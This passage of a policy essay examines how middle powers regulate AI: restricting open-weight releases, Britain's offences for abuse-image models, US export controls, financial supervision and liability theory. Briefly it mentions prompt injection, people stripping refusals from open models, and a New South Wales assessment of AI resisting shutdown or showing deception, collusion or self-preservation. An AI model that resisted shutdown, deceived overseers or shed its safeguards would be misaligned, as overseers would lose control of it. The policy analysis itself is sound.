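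| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, Grok, from 10 January 2026 | Access to the chatbot | Roughly one to three weeks, depending on the country | Limits on editing images of real people | Yes for older text models; xAI had not published the image generator |

DeepSeek told the Italian data protection authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority responded with the order. In South Korea, DeepSeek appointed a local agent, admitted that it had neglected Korean privacy law and agreed to the suspension while it made changes. It later cooperated with Italy's competition authority, which closed a separate case in January 2026, about a year after the order, when DeepSeek promised clearer warnings that its chatbot can invent facts.

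The Italian order did not restrict the model itself. DeepSeek had published the weights of R1 on 20 January 2025 under a licence that allows almost any use, and Microsoft added R1 to its own cloud catalogue the day before the order. An Italian company could still lawfully run the model on its own computers. This is a good outcome for a data protection authority, because the users' data no longer goes to China, but the order would have achieved almost nothing for an authority that considered the model dangerous.

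In the Grok case, X announced within days of the first blocks that the chatbot would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The change can't be attributed to the blocks alone, because regulators in Europe and the US were also pressing the company, and users could get around the blocks with a VPN, which hides their location. If xAI had published the image generator, the same change would have applied only to xAI's own service.

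Britain did not block Grok, but the case exposed a gap in its law. The Online Safety Act covers search services and services where users share content, so Ofcom, the communications regulator, could investigate a chatbot that was part of a social network. A stand-alone chatbot might have been outside Ofcom's powers, according to Mondaq's *Online Safety Reforms To Be Fast-tracked Amid Rising AI Risks* (2026). In February the government promised to close the gap by amending its Crime and Policing Bill. Britain has far more regulators and testers than most middle powers, yet it lacked a clear power over one kind of hosted service.

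### Britain's ban on models made for abuse images

The same bill contains the best example of a middle power restricting models whose weights are public. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images. "Thing" includes programs, electronic information and services, so it covers a file of weights. The maximum sentence is five years. Parallel sections cover Northern Ireland and Scotland, where the definition includes fewer kinds of image.

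This is a release restriction because it forbids people to make a class of models available. It also deals with copying better than a licence would, because possessing a copy is an offence, whereas a licence binds only the original publisher. People who did not know what they had, and had no cause to suspect it, have a defence. A company that stores files for its users commits no offence if it did not know about the model and removes it promptly on finding out. The company therefore has a reason to act on a police report but does not have to inspect everything on its servers.

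The offence is still largely untested. The Act became law on 29 April 2026, but ministers decide when most of it takes effect, and the official text in late August gave no start date for the three sections. According to DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a law firm's guide for police forces, only certain provisions took effect on 29 June. PCB Byrne's *The Crime And Policing Act 2026* (2026) gives 6 November as the start date for others, on violent and incest-themed pornography.

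Even before this offence existed, developers could not check whether their own models would produce abuse images, because making or possessing such images is a crime whatever the motive. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced powers to authorise testing by developers and child protection bodies, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds these images online. The government's factsheet on the Act, published in May 2026, adds that ministers can let suitable organisations possess the banned models to test them. The Act gives Ofcom and the intelligence agencies their own defences but not AISI, which would have to rely on a general defence for preventing crime or get authorisation. The power permits testing but does not require it, and ministers still have to write the regulations.

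### Why purpose is easier to prove than capability

The police can enforce this ban without estimating the model's best performance or comparing it with other models. A model that makes poor images is as illegal as one that makes convincing ones. Prosecutors have to show what the model was made or adapted for, and they can do so with ordinary evidence, such as training pictures on the suspect's computer, the file's name, or messages advertising it. The factsheet describes offenders who train ordinary models on abuse images or on the likeness of a particular child and then sell the resulting models. The Internet Watch Foundation found one web page with links to models of 128 named victims, and a detective can recognise the purpose of such files without any training in machine learning.

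The offence applies to people in the UK and to British nationals and companies abroad, so the police also don't need power over a foreign developer. The UK can usually get help with foreign suspects because many countries punish this material severely and mainstream platforms forbid it. It could not rely on other states' enforcement in this way for a model they consider useful.

Offenders start from general-purpose image models, and the Act does not restrict the release of those models. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". The Act's wording is a little less certain, since it covers making a thing to "facilitate" the creation of abuse images and does not say that this must be the thing's only or main purpose. A court might have to settle the question, but prosecutors are unlikely to seek out such a case.

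Baroness Kidron and three other peers wanted to go further. UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* amendment paper shows that they proposed a duty on providers of online services, explicitly including generative AI, to assess how likely people were to use their services to create abuse images. A provider that found a risk would have had two working days to report it to Ofcom or the National Crime Agency, and regulated providers would have had 14 days to agree on remedies. Parallel Parliament's *Report (2nd Day)* (2026) records the amendment in the Lords on 2 March. The enacted section doesn't contain this duty, which would have required somebody to judge what a general model can do and whether the remedies work.

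Section 99 of the Act, in force since 29 June, forbids making or supplying generators of fake intimate images, with a maximum sentence of three years in prison. The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the generator was made or supplied for that use. Accused suppliers have a defence if they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent its use without the consent of the person shown. An app's supplier could use filters and account bans, but a developer who publishes weights can take steps only before release, and other people can undo many of them. A court would then have to decide which safeguards were reasonable for an open-weight model, which is nearly the same question a licensing office would face. Unlike section 72, section 99 does not cover people who merely possess a copy.

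The approach extends to other crimes when someone visibly adapts a model for them. Britain's Computer Misuse Act already does something similar for hacking tools, making it an offence to make, adapt or supply a program intending that somebody use it to commit a computer crime. That rule would probably cover a seller who trained an open-weight model to break into banks and advertised it to criminals. It would be much harder to apply to the hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards, because people remove refusals for research, for fiction or because refusals annoy them, and the altered file looks the same whatever its owner intends.

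Kimi K3 is harder still to restrict, because Moonshot built it for general work and its ability to find software flaws helps people repair them as well as attack them, so the file's purpose doesn't distinguish the two uses. To keep such a model off the market, a state has to argue that it is too capable, and for that it needs the evaluators, the thresholds and the baseline. The British offence therefore shows that states can act on published weights, but limited capacity may still explain why they don't restrict general-purpose models, which are the cases that explanation was meant to cover.

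### Washington's limited power over published weights

*Where the Weight Lies*, a 2026 Lawfare article by Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Speed Meyers, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like, whether anybody could implement it, and what it would mean for digital sovereignty, a state's control over the technology it depends on. The Atlantic Council illustrates the practical difficulty with Chinese open models. If Washington banned them, it would have to say whether an American company could keep running one on its own servers, whether the ban covered a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, and what happened to a version hosted in Europe.

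Each case needs its own rule and enforcement. An order to Hugging Face stops new downloads from one site, a rule for cloud companies covers rented servers, and only a ban on possession or use reaches a company that already has the model on its own machines. Enforcing such a ban against an ordinary business tool would mean inspecting a lot of private computers. According to Khawam's summary of the American position in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

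Cheung and Wang write that Washington has no legal tool for controlling model weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but did not cover published weights. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect and has not replaced it. Cheung and Wang cite two Chinese legal scholars, Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei, who conclude that uploading a model to Hugging Face still counts as publication under American law, so Chinese models can spread freely.

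Cheung and Wang's claim is right about published weights but too strong as a statement about all weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic seek a licence for two closed models, so it evidently has some power over unpublished weights. It also has powers over technology from hostile countries, which it used in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky's Russian antivirus software, and it might try them against companies that offer Chinese models. But the US still can't recall a published model, even though the largest AI companies, the biggest cloud providers and the main hosting platform are within its jurisdiction. It had the same problem with the encryption program PGP, which spread abroad in 1991 despite export rules that treated strong encryption as a weapon. Investigators pursued PGP's author for three years and then dropped the case.

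So no state can recall published weights, and building a first-rate testing institute would not change that for a middle power. Large powers differ from the others in what they can do before publication, and beyond their borders afterwards. France could stop Mistral from publishing a model, but only Beijing could have stopped K3, and it may start to use that power. According to a Reuters report summarised in ASPI's *China may be closing the AI gates* (2026), Chinese officials spent about a month talking with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) about limiting overseas access to the country's best models, including open-weight ones. At a roundtable in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing had proposed that developers file basic models with the regulator, submit frontier models to a security assessment and export controls, and generally not publish the most sensitive ones.

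If Beijing adopts the limits under discussion, they may apply only to future models. Singapore and Japan, which have built their own models on Chinese ones, could then lose access to later versions without having a say. They would keep the versions they already have, because China can't recall them.

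## How regulating applications works and what it misses

A bank in Singapore that runs a Chinese AI model answers to the Monetary Authority of Singapore, whatever Beijing decides about future models. The authority licenses and inspects the bank, and needs no new law to ask how the bank checks the model's output. This is the main attraction of regulating use for a government with few AI specialists. The firms are on its territory, hold licences they could lose and already send it reports. Most of the harms are also already illegal. A lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the same law whether a clerk or a model made the decision.

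By Bach and Newman's reasoning, a firm complies when complying costs less than the probability of punishment multiplied by the loss. Suppose that checking a model costs a bank $2 million a year, and that defying the regulator could cost it a year's earnings of $200 million. The bank will comply if it thinks the chance of losing those earnings is above 1%. A foreign lab that gives its weights away has no such earnings at stake.

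Officials also do less of the technical work. Of the 136 provisions Schwab and colleagues found on testing AI or checking claims about it, 90 rely on organisations to assess themselves and 30 allow for an independent third party, with some offering a choice. A bank assessing a tool it has already paid for has a reason to be lenient, but it also loses money when the tool makes mistakes, which the developer of an open-weight model usually doesn't.

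### Rules before harm and liability after it

A state can regulate a risky activity in advance, or it can make people pay for the harm they cause. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, an economic analysis that the *Journal of Legal Studies* published in 1984, identified four things that determine which works better:

- whether the authority or the people creating the risk know more about it;
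- whether those people could pay for all the harm;
- whether they might escape a lawsuit;
- what each system costs to run.

Liability works well when the people creating the risk understand it best, can pay damages and expect their victims to sue. It also tends to cost less, because courts deal only with cases where something went wrong, while inspectors have to look at everyone.

Ability to pay and the chance of a lawsuit combine in a simple way. Someone who could cause harm *h*, owns assets *a* and faces a successful claim with probability *q* expects to pay

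*q* × min(*h*, *a*)

where min means the smaller of the two. Take a hospital with good insurance whose diagnostic tool could cause $2 million of harm. If the chance of a successful claim is 50%, the hospital expects to pay $1 million, half the harm. Now take a lab with $5 million whose open-weight model could help someone cause $500 million of harm. If victims have a 5% chance of winning against it, the lab expects to pay $250,000, or 0.05% of the harm. The figures are invented, but a small lab's payment can never exceed its assets, however good the courts are.

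| Shavell's condition | Releasing an open-weight model | Using a model in one application |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who knows more about the risk? | The developer knows the model best, but can't foresee every use; a small ministry knows least | The firm knows its customers and procedures, and its supervisor knows the sector |
| Can the responsible party pay? | Often not, for the worst harms | Usually, because banks hold capital and hospitals have insurance |
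| Is a lawsuit likely? | Rarely: a stranger, often anonymous, comes between the developer and the victim, and the developer may be abroad | More often: the victim knows which firm to sue |
| What does the system cost? | A new licensing office, or long trials about who caused what | Less, because the supervisor and the courts already exist |

For a model release, the developer's limited assets and the small chance of a lawsuit both favour rules made in advance over liability after harm. Shavell concluded that states should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment, and publishing a model that could help someone make a weapon is closer to those activities than to an ordinary accident. But a regulator also needs to know something about the risk, and middle powers are weakest in this respect. Liability and advance rules therefore both work badly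 for a foreign release.

Both work tolerably well for most applications, and a state can use them together. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, found that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little about individual risks and liability weakens when people escape lawsuits or can't pay. But some applications fail the conditions. A two-person company abroad that makes a companion app has no assets to seize and no licence to lose, so it is in much the same position as the lab.

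### Financial supervision

Of the 382 provisions Schwab and colleagues collected, 97 come from 25 instruments that each apply to a single sector. Financial services account for 21 of these provisions, digital services 17, criminal law 12, elections 11, the courts 10, children's safety 9, health 8, cybersecurity 5 and competition 4. All 97 come from ten jurisdictions, and the other ten have no sectoral rules that met the survey's criteria.

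The survey covers only five finance instruments, all of them soft law, but they contain 15 of its 55 "enforceable" soft-law provisions, which are recommendations from a body with enforcement powers. A bank that ignores such a recommendation can expect its supervisor to raise it at their next meeting. In February 2026, for example, the UAE's central bank issued guidance that calls for qualified outsiders to review the cybersecurity of banks' AI suppliers every year. Although this is formally only guidance, an expert reviewer told the survey team that it operates as hard law because a bank that disregards it risks losing its licence.

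In Britain, the Bank of England, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Treasury published a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience in May 2026, the month after Anthropic announced Mythos. The statement builds on existing rules for keeping financial services running, which require firms to decide how much disruption to an important service they can tolerate. British officials had no power to keep Mythos off the market, but they could tell banks to prepare for attackers with a similar model.

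South Korea's financial regulator issued its AI guidelines on 22 January 2026, the day the country's AI Framework Act took effect. In them, the regulator asks financial companies to report immediately if an AI incident that could spread through the financial system has happened or may happen. The Act itself creates no channel for reporting serious incidents, so banks use the one they already had for other financial incidents. The guidelines are voluntary, with no reporting deadline and no consequence for failing to report.

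The Korean example shows that the survey calls a recommendation "enforceable" because of who issued it, which reveals little about what happens to a firm that ignores it. In a separate count, Schwab and colleagues found an enforcement route behind only 32 recommendations in the whole dataset, so 55 is probably too high. India's central bank has published a report proposing adversarial tests and independent audits of financial AI, but none of its provisions counts as enforceable because the report came from an advisory committee.

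Existing reporting duties, when applied to AI, also cover only the events they were written for. A bank has to report a data breach, an outage or a suspicious payment, so its supervisor may never learn of a model failure that causes none of these, even a serious one.

### Purchasing, platforms, courts and elections

Governments have similar leverage over their own suppliers. Japan's guideline for buying generative AI applies its testing requirements through check sheets. Purchasers can also ask about the model itself, since the supplier wants the contract. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to assess whether an AI system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows signs of deception, collusion or self-preservation. Few regulators ask developers for anything this demanding. But a supplier that fails loses only the contract, and everyone else can still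 use the model.

Online safety law applies to platforms and services. Australia's 2024 online safety standard binds suppliers of internet services rather than suppliers of models. All 12 of Britain's binding provisions in the survey are in the Online Safety Act and the Crime and Policing Act, and none puts a duty on providers of general-purpose models. India's 2026 rules remove a platform's legal protection for its users' posts if the platform fails to act. A platform that carries millions of posts a day would have a lot to lose, but the rules do not involve model developers.

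Brazil's rules on AI in its courts are the only sectoral rules in the survey that cover all four of its areas (assessing risk, testing, prohibiting and reporting). The National Council of Justice, which governs the courts, adopted them in a resolution in March 2025. The resolution requires audits of the assessments courts make of their AI. Courts must also report harmful incidents involving generative AI within 72 hours, and the Council can order corrections. The Council could adopt these rules because it was regulating its own institutions and didn't have to persuade a foreign company or a divided legislature. Brazil's general AI bill, which would bind developers, has been before Congress since 2023.

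Brazil's electoral court regulates synthetic campaign material by imposing rules on whoever distributes it. A candidate who circulates a fake video is identifiable and has a party and a campaign at stake, whereas the developer of the video generator may be unaware of the election. Singapore similarly relies on the returning officer, the official who runs the election, to watch for breaches of an election-time ban.

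### Testing methods that anyone can use

Singapore and India publish methods for testing AI and leave firms to apply them. Singapore's AI Verify framework and its 2026 starter kit for applications built on language models cover areas including resistance to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in the text a model reads. India's 2025 guidelines describe compliance steps throughout a system's life. A small company without specialists gets a competent test for free, but a company that skips the test breaks no rule.

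Only four of the 97 sectoral provisions call for evaluation of a general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. Three are in Singapore's health guidelines and one is in a British competition review. Every enforceable sectoral provision applies to a system already in use at a supervised organisation.

### Bans on uses and bans on capabilities

The same preference appears in the prohibitions, of which 90 cover uses and 24 cover capabilities. The use bans are also stronger. About half are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability bans, and about half name a way of detecting a breach, compared with two fifths of the capability bans. Ten of the 24 capability bans come from the UAE, six from Australia and three from India.

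Legislators find it easier to ban a use when an older law already covers the conduct, so bans are most common in manipulation, children's safety, and human rights and justice. For example, they can extend criminal law to synthetic abuse images through an amendment. The most severe risks have few such precedents. The survey found one prohibition concerning help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none concerning offensive hacking ability, though it excluded defence and national security law, which may contain others.

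Even the use bans depend on someone detecting violations. Of the 127 prohibitions, 56% don't mention detection, and most of the rest either leave the regulated party to monitor itself or don't specify who should monitor it. By the survey's percentages, only about eight identify an outside monitor, such as the police or a certification body, and none of the national AI institutes has that role.

### One model, three users

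Suppose a foreign lab publishes an open-weight model, and three users in Britain download it.

When a bank adapts an AI model to answer customers and handle complaints, it is responsible for the service no matter who made the model. It must keep its important services running and treat customers fairly. Its staff may notice a fault first, or its customers will complain, and it has to tell its regulators about serious problems. The regulators can punish the bank and its managers even if they have no power over the lab that made the model. In 2018 the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new IT system run by a sister company, and many of them couldn't use their accounts. Regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022, partly for failing to manage the risk of relying on a supplier, and fined its former chief information officer £81,620 in 2023.

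A British company uses the same model to build a tool that flags possible tumours on scans, and a hospital buys it. Software meant for diagnosis normally counts as a medical device, so the company has to meet safety requirements before selling it and report serious incidents to the medicines and devices regulator. The hospital owes its patients reasonable care and must tell them when it has seriously harmed them. A radiologist who disagrees with the tool may notice a fault the same day, but a missed tumour may take a year to come to light. Once a fault is found, the regulator can take the tool off the market, and patients can sue the hospital or the company.

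The third user is a fraudster who runs the model on a rented server and uses it to write to pensioners, posing as their bank. He has no licence and reports to nobody. The only check on him is the criminal law, under which fraud carries up to ten years in prison. Victims usually notice only after their money has gone. He can be punished if the police find him and he is in Britain or a country that will extradite him. The lab has broken no British law merely by publishing a general-purpose model, and the cloud company may never know what he used its server for.

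Britain has responded to this kind of fraud by placing duties on payment firms, which it can find. Since October 2024, they have generally had to reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into sending money within the UK, up to £85,000 a claim, with the sending and receiving firms splitting the cost. This gives banks a reason to delay a strange payment and ring the customer. Israel's money-laundering authority has adapted an existing reporting trigger by telling banks to file a report when they suspect that a customer's conduct involves generative AI or deepfakes. Both measures work even if nobody learns which model the fraudster used.

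### Misuse that no supervisor sees

If the fraudster asked the same model for help with poisoning a reservoir, no payment would pass through a bank, and no regulated firm would have anything to report. Banks and hospitals are already careful because they have licences and reputations to protect, but the people most likely to do serious harm on purpose are generally not supervised by anyone. Leicht points out in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that AI can empower criminals everywhere, including in countries that have adopted little of it. A country can regulate every AI application on its territory and still suffer an attack that someone planned with a model abroad.

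Regulating applications also comes late, because a ban on a use takes effect only once somebody has misused the model, whereas a model's capabilities can be tested before release. Schwab and colleagues argue that a model acquires its abilities in training and that every system built on it inherits them, but that no single application reveals them all. A supervisor examining a bank's chatbot, for example, has no reason to ask whether the same underlying model could find flaws in a power station's software.

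Users of open weights can also add abilities that the original training did not produce. Much of this work happens on private computers, where a regulator of applications would not see it.

One reply is that criminal law applies to everyone, licensed or not, and often covers attempts as well as completed crimes. Britain's new offence concerning models made to generate abuse images shows that legislators can extend it to the tools. Its weak point is detection. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions in the survey, 27 specify no way to detect a breach, largely because criminal statutes and ethics charters leave that to complaints, ordinary policing or public pressure. Shavell's reasoning about money also applies to prison. A longer sentence doesn't deter someone who expects to get away or intends to die in the attack, and no sentence is proportionate to thousands of deaths.

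Governments can also make the targets harder to attack. A government can order water companies and hospitals to fix their software because they are on its territory, and fixing a flaw helps whether the attacker uses an American model, a Chinese one or none. India has added AI-assisted attacks to the events that organisations must report to its computer emergency team within six hours, which lets the team warn others. Open models also lag closed ones by a few months, which gives defenders time to prepare for an ability they have seen in a closed model.

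Hardening works best against hacking. Software makers can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, though many small organisations will take months to install it. Nobody can protect a population against a new virus that quickly. Governments can still require companies that make DNA to order to check their customers, and they can monitor for outbreaks and stockpile protective equipment, but these measures cost more and leave larger gaps. Biological weapons are therefore the hardest case for a country that regulates only use. Most of the harm would come before any court could act, and the outbreak could begin in a country without such checks.

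### Leicht's case for deployment

In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht accepts that middle powers are badly exposed to AI misuse. He suggests that the harm may appear there first, because their governments focus less on AI and their rich populations attract criminals. He wants AI safety campaigners to stop trying to influence American and Chinese developers from outside. He thinks a worried United States might try to regulate the models, but "the EU can't regulate the models", so European governments would have to pay for defences instead.

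He treats conditions on market entry as attempts to control development, because no company can afford to build a separate model for each market. He thinks such rules work best the first time they are tried and when few politicians are paying attention, as with Europe's data protection law. AI now gets far too much attention for that. US officials watch for foreign rules that bind American companies, European governments fear retaliation, and he doubts that a Democratic administration would be more welcoming. He also thinks that campaigners lose credibility at home when they ask their country to spend its limited influence over the US on a benefit for the whole world, and that the attempt lets American opponents of regulation dismiss safety rules as a European import.

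Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine model providers and restrict their models, so "can't" is wrong as a statement of law. Leicht wrote before then, but his argument was always mainly about politics. He calls the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice a very effective tool, but he expects enforcement to fail when a rule becomes burdensome enough for a developer to ask the American government for help. The first contested fine would be a fair test of that prediction, although small countries have no comparable powers.

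Leicht uses "deployment" to mean much more than rules for the firms that use AI. He wants middle powers to speed up defensive technology, protect their citizens from losing work and income to American companies, and avoid the conflicts that could follow if some countries gain powerful AI much sooner than others. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, he adds that they should offer sites and electricity for American data centres in return for secure access to the best models. He recommends labour laws like Denmark's, which let employers dismiss people easily while the state supports and retrains them. In *The Race Worth Winning*, Leicht and Ball (2026) similarly argue that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies.

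Schwab and colleagues are therefore only partly right that middle powers already follow Leicht's advice. A guideline that tells banks to check their AI suppliers is a rule about deployment, but it doesn't fund a vaccine or secure access to a model. Leicht even objects to procurement rules that already require governments in much of Europe and East Asia to favour domestic models, because he thinks they will leave those economies with worse tools. Schwab and colleagues found no such preference in their sample, perhaps because they collected rules about risk and not industrial policy.

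Their suggestion that the focus on applications was deliberate is still a hypothesis. The pattern became sharper when they reran their main analysis without the twelve instruments that define AI only by what it produces, so it isn't caused by which instruments they included. But statutes rarely record whether their drafters considered regulating models and decided against it.

This design has a serious gap even in the area it covers. Every reporting duty in the survey requires a single organisation to report on what it controls, and no instrument creates a body to combine the reports across models or sectors. If a fault in one open-weight model caused errors at three hospitals and a mortgage lender in the same month, they would report to different regulators, if they reported at all. Each regulator might then handle its own case correctly while the fault continued to cause errors for other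 users.

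## Whether lack of capacity explains the policy

A government that regulates AI in its banks but leaves model releases alone may have lacked the means to restrict them. It may also have wanted cheap models for its own firms, feared how the United States would react, or doubted that open models are dangerous enough to justify the effort. All four explanations fit a country that regulates only the use of AI, so we can't tell from that policy alone which is correct. But they make different predictions about who will try to restrict releases and what would change a government's mind.

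| Explanation | Who should try to restrict releases | What should change a government's mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lack of capacity | Countries with testers, legal powers and a large market | Gaining any of these |
| Industry and cheap adoption | Countries with few firms that build on open models | Losing hope of a local industry |
| Fear of Washington | Countries that depend little on US trade and models; anyone dealing with a Chinese model | A change in US policy |
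| Doubt about the danger | Countries that have seen the most alarming evidence | A serious incident or test result |

### Countries with testers and countries with bills

Schwab and colleagues found that eleven of their twenty jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI models. They also found that Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, none of which is among the eleven, each have a bill that would require developers to test their models.

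| Binding duty on developers to test | Has an evaluation body | Has none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In force | EU, South Korea (France and Germany through EU law) | None |
| In a bill | None | Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria |
| Neither | UK, Japan, Canada, Australia, India, Singapore, Switzerland | Israel, Peru, South Africa, Taiwan, United Arab Emirates |

If a shortage of testers stopped governments from trying to regulate, the bills should have come from countries that have testers, and the table does not show that pattern. It does support the weaker claim that a country needs some capacity to pass such a law, because no country without an evaluation body has one in force. But that claim rests on two cases, and one of them is the EU, which set up its AI Office to enforce the AI Act, so its decision to regulate came before it had the testers.

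Market size doesn't explain which countries have enacted such a duty either. South Korea's economy is smaller than those of Japan, the UK, India, Canada and Brazil, none of which has enacted a duty comparable to South Korea's.

The four bills are not equally good evidence of what their governments want. Brazil's passed the Senate in December 2024, and Chile's passed the lower house in October 2025. Nigeria's came from the communications ministry. Kenya's came from one nominated senator, Karen Nyamu, who introduced it while the ICT ministry was still consulting on a national AI policy (Orembo, 2026, *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression*).

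The Chilean and Nigerian bills would restrict releases less than their reputation suggests. The Chilean bill excludes open-source components unless they are marketed as high-risk products, according to La Tercera's *Inteligencia artificial*, so it probably would not apply to most published weights. Nigeria's bill comes closest to a release restriction. According to iAfrica's *Nigeria Moves to Approve Landmark Law Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, developers would need a licence or registration before deploying an AI system in the Nigerian market, and regulators could block systems they consider harmful. Fines could reach 2% of a provider's annual gross revenue. If that means worldwide revenue, a company earning $10 billion a year would risk a $200 million fine, compared with about $21,000 under the Korean Act. Even so, a lab that posts weights on an American site and deploys nothing in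 Nigeria could argue that it needs no licence.

### Promises that lapsed as institutes grew

Britain, Canada and Australia lost interest in binding rules for developers at about the same time as they set up institutes to test AI models. In July 2024, when the UK's institute was eight months old, the new Labour government promised to seek legislation placing requirements on developers of the most powerful models. A draft bill due by the end of that year never appeared, according to Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech*. The government's programme for the parliamentary session that began in May 2026 contained no AI bill. According to Mondaq's *King's Speech 2026* (2026), AI appeared mainly in plans for sandboxes, where firms can try out products under relaxed rules.

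Canada introduced an AI bill in 2022, and in late 2023 its government proposed extending the bill to general-purpose systems. The bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament was prorogued, two months after the Canadian institute opened, and the government has not revived it. In September 2024, Australia proposed mandatory safeguards that would have covered the most capable general-purpose models. It dropped the proposal in its National AI Plan of December 2025, days after announcing its institute.

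More capacity therefore didn't lead to more restriction in these three countries. The capacity explanation could still be right if testers taught governments how hard such a rule would be to apply, and interest fell as a result. But the timing has a simpler explanation. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 opposed to foreign regulation of American technology companies, and governments around the world were competing for AI investment.

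An institute can also take the place of a law, because a minister who can point to a respected institute is under less pressure to produce a bill. Of the 136 evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues found, 23 set up institutes, toolkits or standards programmes without requiring any tests. The UK, Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European Commission all built capacity first, and most of them have yet to impose duties.

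### Why the bills have not passed

| Country | Last reported stage by early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| UK | No AI bill; in October the government proposed a clause on AI companies in a cyber security bill |
| Brazil | Passed the Senate; on 5 November it was waiting for a committee opinion in the lower house |
| Chile | Passed the lower house; a Senate committee approved it in general on 26 October |
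| Kenya | A Senate committee recommended not proceeding |
| Nigeria | In its third reading in the Senate in July |

Hugo Motta, the speaker of Brazil's lower house, said on 1 June that the house would vote on the AI bill that month (Bernardes (2026), *Câmara deve votar regulamentação de IA ainda em junho, diz Hugo Motta*). Five months later the lead deputy had still not filed his opinion. About 40 related bills are attached to it, according to the Rio Times' *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). The bill would make developers pay for copyrighted material they use in training, which gives publishers and technology companies a reason to fight over it that is unrelated to testing. Any change by the lower house would send the bill back to the Senate, and most of its provisions would take effect two years after publication.

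Chile's government changed in March, and in May the new science minister, Ximena Lincolao, told senators that she would replace the previous government's bill with one, inspired by Japan and Singapore, that punishes errors after they happen. According to Diario Financiero's *Gobierno ingresará proyecto para sustituir la propuesta de regulación*, she wanted sanctions proportionate to concrete harm, not theoretical risk. Her plan does include audits and compulsory insurance for companies that develop or use AI, which would help when firms can't afford to pay for the damage they cause.

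Her replacement text never arrived, so the committee unanimously approved the older bill in general and left the details for later. Gandolfi (2026) cautions in *Ley de IA en Chile* that the vote endorsed the idea of legislating but settled none of the obligations. Even so, the bill went further than two Chilean experts had expected when they told Schwab and colleagues that it would not advance in its present form.

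Chile also comes closest to a capacity problem among these cases, but its legislators withheld the capacity themselves. When the lower house passed the bill, proposals to have the data protection agency supervise it, to set up a procedure for sanctions and to list the high-risk systems all failed to get enough votes. The house therefore sent on a bill that imposed duties but gave no body the power to enforce them. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley* reports that the Senate's summary still describes a supervisory body with the power to audit and fine, so it remains open whether the law will have an enforcer.

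The Kenyan committee worried that harsh penalties and compliance rules would stifle local innovation (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). By December it was recommending that legislation wait for a national policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). Critics had objected in March that the bill would create three new bodies alongside existing regulators, and that Kenyan developers who build on global models might be unable to supply the audit records it required (HapaKenya, 2026, *Kenya’s proposed AI Bill is a threat to innovation and freedom*). Their concern was mostly whether small companies could comply, and much less whether the state could check them.

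Supporters of Nigeria's bill expected it to pass by March 2026. In July the chairman of the Senate's technology committee, Shuaib Salisu, said it was in its third reading and would become law within weeks, according to *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (Okonji, 2026). That was optimistic, since the House of Representatives must also pass the bill. The House had completed only a first reading by the spring, according to Biometric Update's *Nigerian Deputy Speaker touts DPI bill as 'historic opportunity'*. AI is one part of a long bill that also covers electronic contracts, digital signatures and government services, so the delay may have little to do with AI.

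The unpassed bills are therefore weak evidence for the capacity explanation. These states haven't managed to legislate, but the reported obstacles are copyright, a change of government, local business and a slow parliament. Many bills on easier subjects fail for similar reasons.

### India's permission requirement

India came closest to requiring a licence for AI models, and it withdrew the requirement within two weeks. On 1 March 2024, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent online platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's explicit permission before making "under-tested" or unreliable AI models available to Indian users, and to label the output as possibly wrong. Platforms had 15 days to report what they had done to comply. The general election was weeks away, and a minister had just accused Google of breaking Indian law after its Gemini chatbot answered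 a question about whether the prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a fascist.

The advisory named no office to examine models and set no standard for an adequate test and no deadline for deciding on applications. Lawyers questioned whether the ministry could require permission through an advisory, and the ministry itself presented the advisory as something short of binding law. India also had no safety institute at the time. The government announced one in January 2025.

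Start-ups and investors objected first. Aravind Srinivas, the Indian-born head of the American AI company Perplexity, called the advisory a bad move, and founders building AI tools for Indian users said it would drive them away. On 4 March the junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, explained that the rule was meant for large platforms and would not apply to start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission and status report requirements but kept the labelling requirement.

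In its public explanations, the ministry did not blame a lack of staff to process applications. Limiting the rule to large platforms would have sharply cut the number of applications, but Chandrasekhar presented the limit as relief for start-ups. Officials may have realised privately that they couldn't run the scheme. If so, they realised it after issuing the advisory, because a ministry deterred by its lack of testers would not have published the requirement. The Indian case fits the industry explanation better, because the government was willing to restrict models for political reasons but gave way when local companies complained.

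### The reasons governments give

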